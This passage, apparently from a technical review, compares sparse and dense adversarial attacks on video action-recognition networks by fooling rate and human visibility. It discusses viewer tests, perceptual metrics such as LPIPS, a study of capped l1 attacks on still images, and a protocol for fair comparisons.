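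Restricting the attack to those patches barely reduced its success. With a limit of 2 levels, it caused 39.10% of attempts to fail, compared with 39.15% when it could change the whole image. Zhang and colleagues don't compare the selected patches with random ones, so the attention map may not explain this result. The attack alters every image the robot receives, so it is sparse only within each image. Its success therefore doesn't show that changing a few moments of the video would make the robot fail.

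## Sparse and dense attacks compared on success and visibility

In published tests, the best sparse attacks fool video classifiers about as often as dense ones. It is much less certain whether they are harder to see. The best evidence is one small test with viewers, in which the attacks changed a single whole frame rather than scattered pixels.

### The attacks side by side

The table shows untargeted attacks, although Du and colleagues don't say which kind theirs were. Sizes are in levels from 0 to 255.

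| Attack | Network and dataset | Frames changed | Pixels changed | Size of change | Fooling rate | Time or queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White-box** | | | | | | |
| Superpixel, Du and colleagues | LRCN, UCF101 | 10 of 16 | 187 | unclear | 100% | 26.8 s |
| l2,1, rerun by Du and colleagues | LRCN, UCF101 | 10 of 16 | up to 62.5% | not given | 100% | 28.3 s |
| l2,1, Wei and colleagues | Recurrent, UCF101 | 8 of 40 | up to 20% | 0.61 per changed frame (probably) | 100% | not given |
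| l2,1, Wei and colleagues | Recurrent, UCF101 | 1 of 40 | up to 2.5% | 1.93 in that frame (probably) | 59.7% | 0.09 s per round |
| DeepSAVA, Mu and colleagues | I3D, UCF101 | 1 of 40 | up to 2.5% | not given in levels | 99.9% | about 16 s |
| One frame, Hwang and colleagues | I3D, Kinetics-400 | 1 of 32 | up to 3.1% | at most 2 | 83% | 30 rounds |
| Flickering, Pony and colleagues | I3D, Kinetics-400 | 90 of 90 | 100% | 2.6 on average | 100% | not given |
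| **Black-box** | | | | | | |
| Superpixel, Du and colleagues | LRCN, UCF101 | 3 of 16 | 437 | not given | 84% or 96% | 19,677 queries |
| V-BAD, rerun by Du and colleagues | LRCN, UCF101 | 16 of 16 | 100% | not given | 76% | 40,265 queries |
| V-BAD, Jiang and colleagues | Recurrent, UCF101 | 32 of 32 | 100% | at most 13 | 100% | 784 queries |
| TenAd, Haghjooei and Rezghi | C3D, UCF101 | 16 of 16 | 100% | 4.29 on average | 98.1% | about 22 queries (doubtful) |
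| AstFocus | C3D, HMDB51 | about 10 of 16 | moving patches | 3.35 on average | 100% | 2,227 queries |
| AstFocus without selection | C3D, HMDB51 | 16 of 16 | 100% | 6.37 on average | 73.3% | 3,662 queries |

Few of these rows can be compared fairly. The white-box superpixel attack and the l2,1 rerun use the same network, dataset and number of frames, but the size of the change is missing for one and unreliable for the other. The two V-BAD rows differ so much that the superpixel attack's lead over the rerun may be due more to tuning than to sparsity.

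The two versions of AstFocus give the closest comparison of sparse and dense attacks, because they differ only in whether the attack selects frames and regions. The version that selects them fooled more videos and used 39% fewer queries. If MAP is averaged over the whole clip and the attack changed ten frames, the average change within those frames was about 5.4 levels, still below the dense version's 6.37. The test used only 20 videos.

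The sparse attack's advantage probably comes from an easier search. A dense attack can leave any pixel unchanged, so it can also produce every sparse perturbation. With the same limit on each pixel and a perfect search, it would never do worse than a sparse attack. In practice the search is imperfect, especially when the attacker has to estimate gradients from queries.

Restricting an attack to one frame can also make it much less successful. Mu and colleagues made a sparse version of the flickering attack that shifts the colour of the first frame only. It fooled I3D on 1.15% of UCF101 videos and none from HMDB51, although the dense version had fooled an I3D network on every Kinetics-400 video. The sparse version fooled their LSTM network on 48.48% of UCF101 videos, close to the l2,1 attack's 52.77%. The first frame is a poor choice on I3D, so shifting the colour of a better-chosen frame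 might have fooled it more often.

### One total change, spread two ways

Suppose each pixel in the usual 16-frame clip has a single brightness value. An attack that changes brightness by 40,000 levels in total could change 200 pixels by 200 levels each, enough to turn a dark pixel almost white, or all 200,704 pixels by about 0.2 levels each. The last column below shows a dense perturbation with the same l2 norm as the 200-pixel one.

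| Measure | 200 pixels | All pixels, same total | All pixels, same l2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change per changed pixel | 200 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| Total change | 40,000 | 40,000 | about 1,267,000 |
| MAP over the clip | 0.2 | 0.2 | 6.3 |
| l2 norm | 2,828 | 89 | 2,828 |
| Pixels changed | 200 | 200,704 | 200,704 |

The first two perturbations have the same MAP, but the first leaves 200 bright specks and the second would disappear when software rounds the pixel values to whole levels. The nearest dense equivalent that remains after rounding would change 40,000 pixels by one level each.

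Even if all 200 pixels changed from black to white, the MAP would be 0.25, a quarter of the score for a dense attack that changes each pixel by one level. But the dense attack would probably be much harder to see.

Counting changed pixels favours sparse attacks even more directly, since the one-level dense attack then scores about 1,000 times worse than the 200 specks. The l-infinity norm favours dense attacks, because one bright pixel scores as badly as a clip full of them.

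### What viewers notice

The visibility of a changed pixel depends on its contrast with its neighbours, its size on the screen, how busy the surroundings are and how long it lasts. A white speck that stands out on a plain wall may be lost in gravel. The eye adds up light over about a tenth of a second, so a speck that lasts for one 40-millisecond frame looks fainter than one that stays. But a speck in every other frame of a 25-frame-per-second video flickers 12.5 times a second, close to the rate at which people are most sensitive to flicker.

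If an attacker applied the superpixel attack to the original video, the specks would appear as separate flashes, with about ten clean frames between sampled frames. Someone watching only the 16 sampled frames would see the specks in much quicker succession. Neither Du and colleagues nor Wei and colleagues report a test with viewers.

Hwang and colleagues tested whether viewers could notice their alterations. They altered one frame in each of four videos, at four strengths and for three networks, which gave 48 altered videos. Fifteen people watched each original and its altered version for three seconds each, in random order with a grey screen between them, and said whether they noticed a difference. Some pairs showed the same original twice, to measure false alarms. The participants also compared the altered and original frames as still images, shown for two seconds each.

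The stronger perturbations were easy to spot in still images. In the videos, people reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos, even with a perturbation limit of up to 16 levels. They easily detected the flickering attack, which changes every frame.

This is good evidence that a single frame of moderate noise can escape notice, and it counts against the objection that an altered frame stands out because its neighbours are clean. But the test used only four videos and fifteen people, so it doesn't show that this holds for every kind of scene. We can also learn little from it about the superpixel attack, which can change a pixel by far more than 16 levels and usually alters several frames. The test also didn't cover the strongest one-frame attacks. Hwang and colleagues' universal perturbations fooled all three networks on more than 80% of new videos, but with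 a limit of 32 levels, twice the largest change the viewers saw.

The visibility of flicker can depend more on its speed than on its size. In *Over the Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony and colleagues compare two perturbations of a juggling video, which they chose because it was hard to attack. One had an average offset (MAP) of 7.6 levels and changed by 12.3 levels from frame to frame. The other had a MAP of 19 levels but changed by only 5.6, and they found it less noticeable. This is their own judgement of one video, but it fits the idea that people tolerate slow changes in lighting better than rapid ones.

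People may name the action correctly and still notice the change, as with the digits in the 2015 study. Those who notice it may not suspect an attack. Pony and colleagues point out that a viewer may see flicker and blame the lighting.

In practice, viewers rarely have the original video to compare. The paired test used by Hwang and colleagues is therefore strict, and an attack that people detect in it might still go unnoticed in a security recording. A useful second test would show people one video at a time and ask whether anything looked odd, without mentioning attacks.

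### Perceptual measures and time

Researchers often use a formula in place of viewers. LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs two pictures through a trained image network and compares the features it extracts:

LPIPS = Σₗ average over positions of ‖wₗ × (fₗ(x) − fₗ(x′))‖².

Here fₗ is the list of features at one position in layer l, scaled to a standard length, and wₗ holds the weights, which are fitted to people's judgements of which pictures look more alike. A higher score means a larger difference. Because the features describe edges, textures and shapes, LPIPS can distinguish changes with the same MAP, such as a slight brightening and a scatter of specks. A related measure, DISTS, also compares the pictures' overall texture, so it is less sensitive to the exact position of fine details, such as blades of grass.

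Both measures compare still images. Researchers usually apply them to video by scoring each frame and averaging the scores, which ignores the order of the frames. Suppose one attack brightens every frame by 5 levels, and another alternately brightens and darkens frames by 5 levels. The frame scores would be similar, but the first video would look steady and the second would flicker.

Averaging also hides whether a change is concentrated in a few frames. One frame with an LPIPS of 0.32 among 15 clean ones gives an average of 0.02, the same as a clip in which every frame scores 0.02. The viewer test suggests that a brief change is less visible than the same frame shown as a still, but dividing by 16 may not lower the score by the right amount. Averages of SSIM have the same problem.

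The simplest addition is to extend the roughness measure for flicker to every pixel:

temporal change = average of |Eₜ₊₁ − Eₜ|.

This would separate the steady brightening from the alternating one, but it still wouldn't account for movement in the scene, which can hide a change or make it more obvious. Another weakness of LPIPS is that it depends on a neural network, and an adversarial perturbation might affect that network's features more than it affects what a person sees.

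### Does concentration help an attack succeed?

White-box attacks with an l1 budget, which limits the total size of all the changes, tend to put much of that budget into a few colour values. These large changes might be unusually good at fooling a network, or they might result only from how the attacks search. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested this on still images in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*

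They kept the total budget fixed and capped the change to any single value. The budget for ImageNet photographs was 5,100 levels, so with a cap of 4 levels, an attack must change at least 1,275 values to use it all. The attack applies the cap at every step of its search, so it can shift the change to other values when one reaches the cap.

For each attack and network, they then looked for the tightest cap that kept at least 95% of the original success rate. These are some of the results, where APGD, SLIDE and FMN are three existing l1 attacks:

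| Network and attack | Success without a cap | Tightest cap | Success with the cap | Fall in median largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, APGD | 89.03% | 4 levels | 84.99% | 97% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, SLIDE | 86.29% | 8 levels | 83.42% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet, FMN | 89.69% | 8 levels | 88.77% | 84% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, APGD | 63.50% | 4 levels | 67.25% | 96% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, APGD | 96.04% | 16 levels | 92.65% | 80% |

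A cap of 32 levels or less was enough for all 18 combinations of attack and ordinarily trained network. The median attack kept 97% of its success while its largest change fell by 80%. Concentration therefore seems to contribute little to the attacks' success on these networks.

Capping the perturbation at 32 levels raised the attack's success rate on the transformer, ViT-B/16, to 78.75%. The uncapped attack was also allowed to use every capped perturbation, so its search had missed ones that worked. On ResNet-50, a similar gap between the capped and uncapped attacks shrank from 4 percentage points to 2 when the attack could try five times.

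Capped attacks might look less concentrated only because they use less of the budget. To check, Shirian and colleagues took successful capped perturbations and reran the uncapped attack on the same images with exactly the same total change. They measured the spread with

effective support = (l1 norm)² / (l2 norm)²,

which equals the number of changed values when all the changes are the same size. It would be 200 for the specks in the earlier example and 200,704 for the even spread. With APGD on ResNet-50, the median was 1,770 with the cap and 215 without it, and the median largest change was 4 levels compared with 117. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of these images. That figure can't show which version is stronger, because the test included only images on which the capped attack had already worked, but it does show that very different arrangements of the same total change can fool the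 network.

The capped perturbations also scored better on perceptual measures. Median LPIPS on ResNet-50 fell by 68% for APGD, 26% for SLIDE and 38% for FMN. Shirian and colleagues caution that these results don't establish what people can see.

Clipping large changes after an attack has finished is much less effective than limiting them from the start. On CIFAR-10, APGD had a success rate of 46.72% when its finished perturbation was clipped to 16 levels, compared with 92.21% when the cap applied throughout the attack. For FMN, the rates were 3.83% and 91.94%. A finished perturbation depends on its large changes, even though the attack could have found another one without them.

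On two networks trained to resist small changes to every value, APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested, including 64 levels. This fits the idea that protection against dense changes may not extend to concentrated ones. But SLIDE kept its success on the same networks with caps of 64 and 4 levels, so the effect of a cap also depends on the attack.

All of this assumes a fixed total change. An attack that may change only 200 pixels has to change each of them more. Like the image attack ATOS, the superpixel attack could perhaps make its specks much fainter by changing several thousand pixels instead of a few hundred. Its pixel count would be worse, but the video might well look better. I expect the result to carry over to undefended video networks, but Shirian and colleagues tested only still images, with full access to the network.

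### What a fair test would involve

A fair comparison has to give each attack the same task and the same visibility, as people judge it:

1. Pick one network and a large set of videos that it classifies correctly. Give every attack the same frames and the same goal, either targeted or untargeted.
2. Tune every attack on separate videos, with the same computing time or number of queries.
3. Run each attack at several strengths. Enforce the limit during the search, since clipping the result afterwards can make a good attack look useless.
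4. Save the results as ordinary video files and check that they still fool the network.
5. Show people the original and the altered video in random order, at normal speed, and ask which one is altered.
6. For each attack, find the strength at which people answer correctly 75% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty. Compare the fooling rates at that strength.

Asking viewers which video is altered is better than asking whether they see a difference, because some people say yes more readily than others. For black-box attacks, the query count should include the queries used to select frames and train any agents, and each failed attack should count as using the full query limit. Adding random frames and random pixels as controls would show how much the selection methods contribute.

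Reliably distinguishing a 90% fooling rate from a 95% one takes roughly 430 videos per attack if the attacks are tested on different videos. Testing both on the same videos usually reduces that number.

Mu and colleagues come closest to matching the size of the change across attacks, because they test DeepSAVA and the l2,1 attack under fixed limits. But they did not use viewers to set those limits. They took them from earlier work on still images, along with the claim that an l2,1 distance of 4 is imperceptible.

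They also tried to combine success and size in one number, by counting each failure as if it had used the maximum allowed distance:

score = f × (average distance of successful attacks) + (1 − f) × (maximum distance),

where f is the fooling rate. On I3D, with a maximum l2,1 distance of 0.1, the l2,1 attack scored 0.092 and DeepSAVA 0.055, where lower is better. Almost all of the l2,1 attack's score comes from failures, since it fooled only 11% of the videos. Its successful perturbations averaged about 0.03, smaller than DeepSAVA's, though they were presumably on the easiest videos. On the LSTM network, DeepSAVA fooled slightly more videos (57.11% against 54.31%) but scored worse on both l2,1 distance and SSIM. A single score hides this trade-off, so it is better to report success at several fixed levels of visibility.

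The AstFocus study is the best published comparison with matched queries. It ran sparse attacks and the dense V-BAD on the same networks with the same query limit, and measured visibility with MAP. Hwang and colleagues came closest to comparing visibility directly, because they showed people both a one-frame attack and a dense flickering attack. Their comparison is incomplete because they did not report how often the flickering videos fooled the networks, or adjust both attacks until people found them equally hard to detect.
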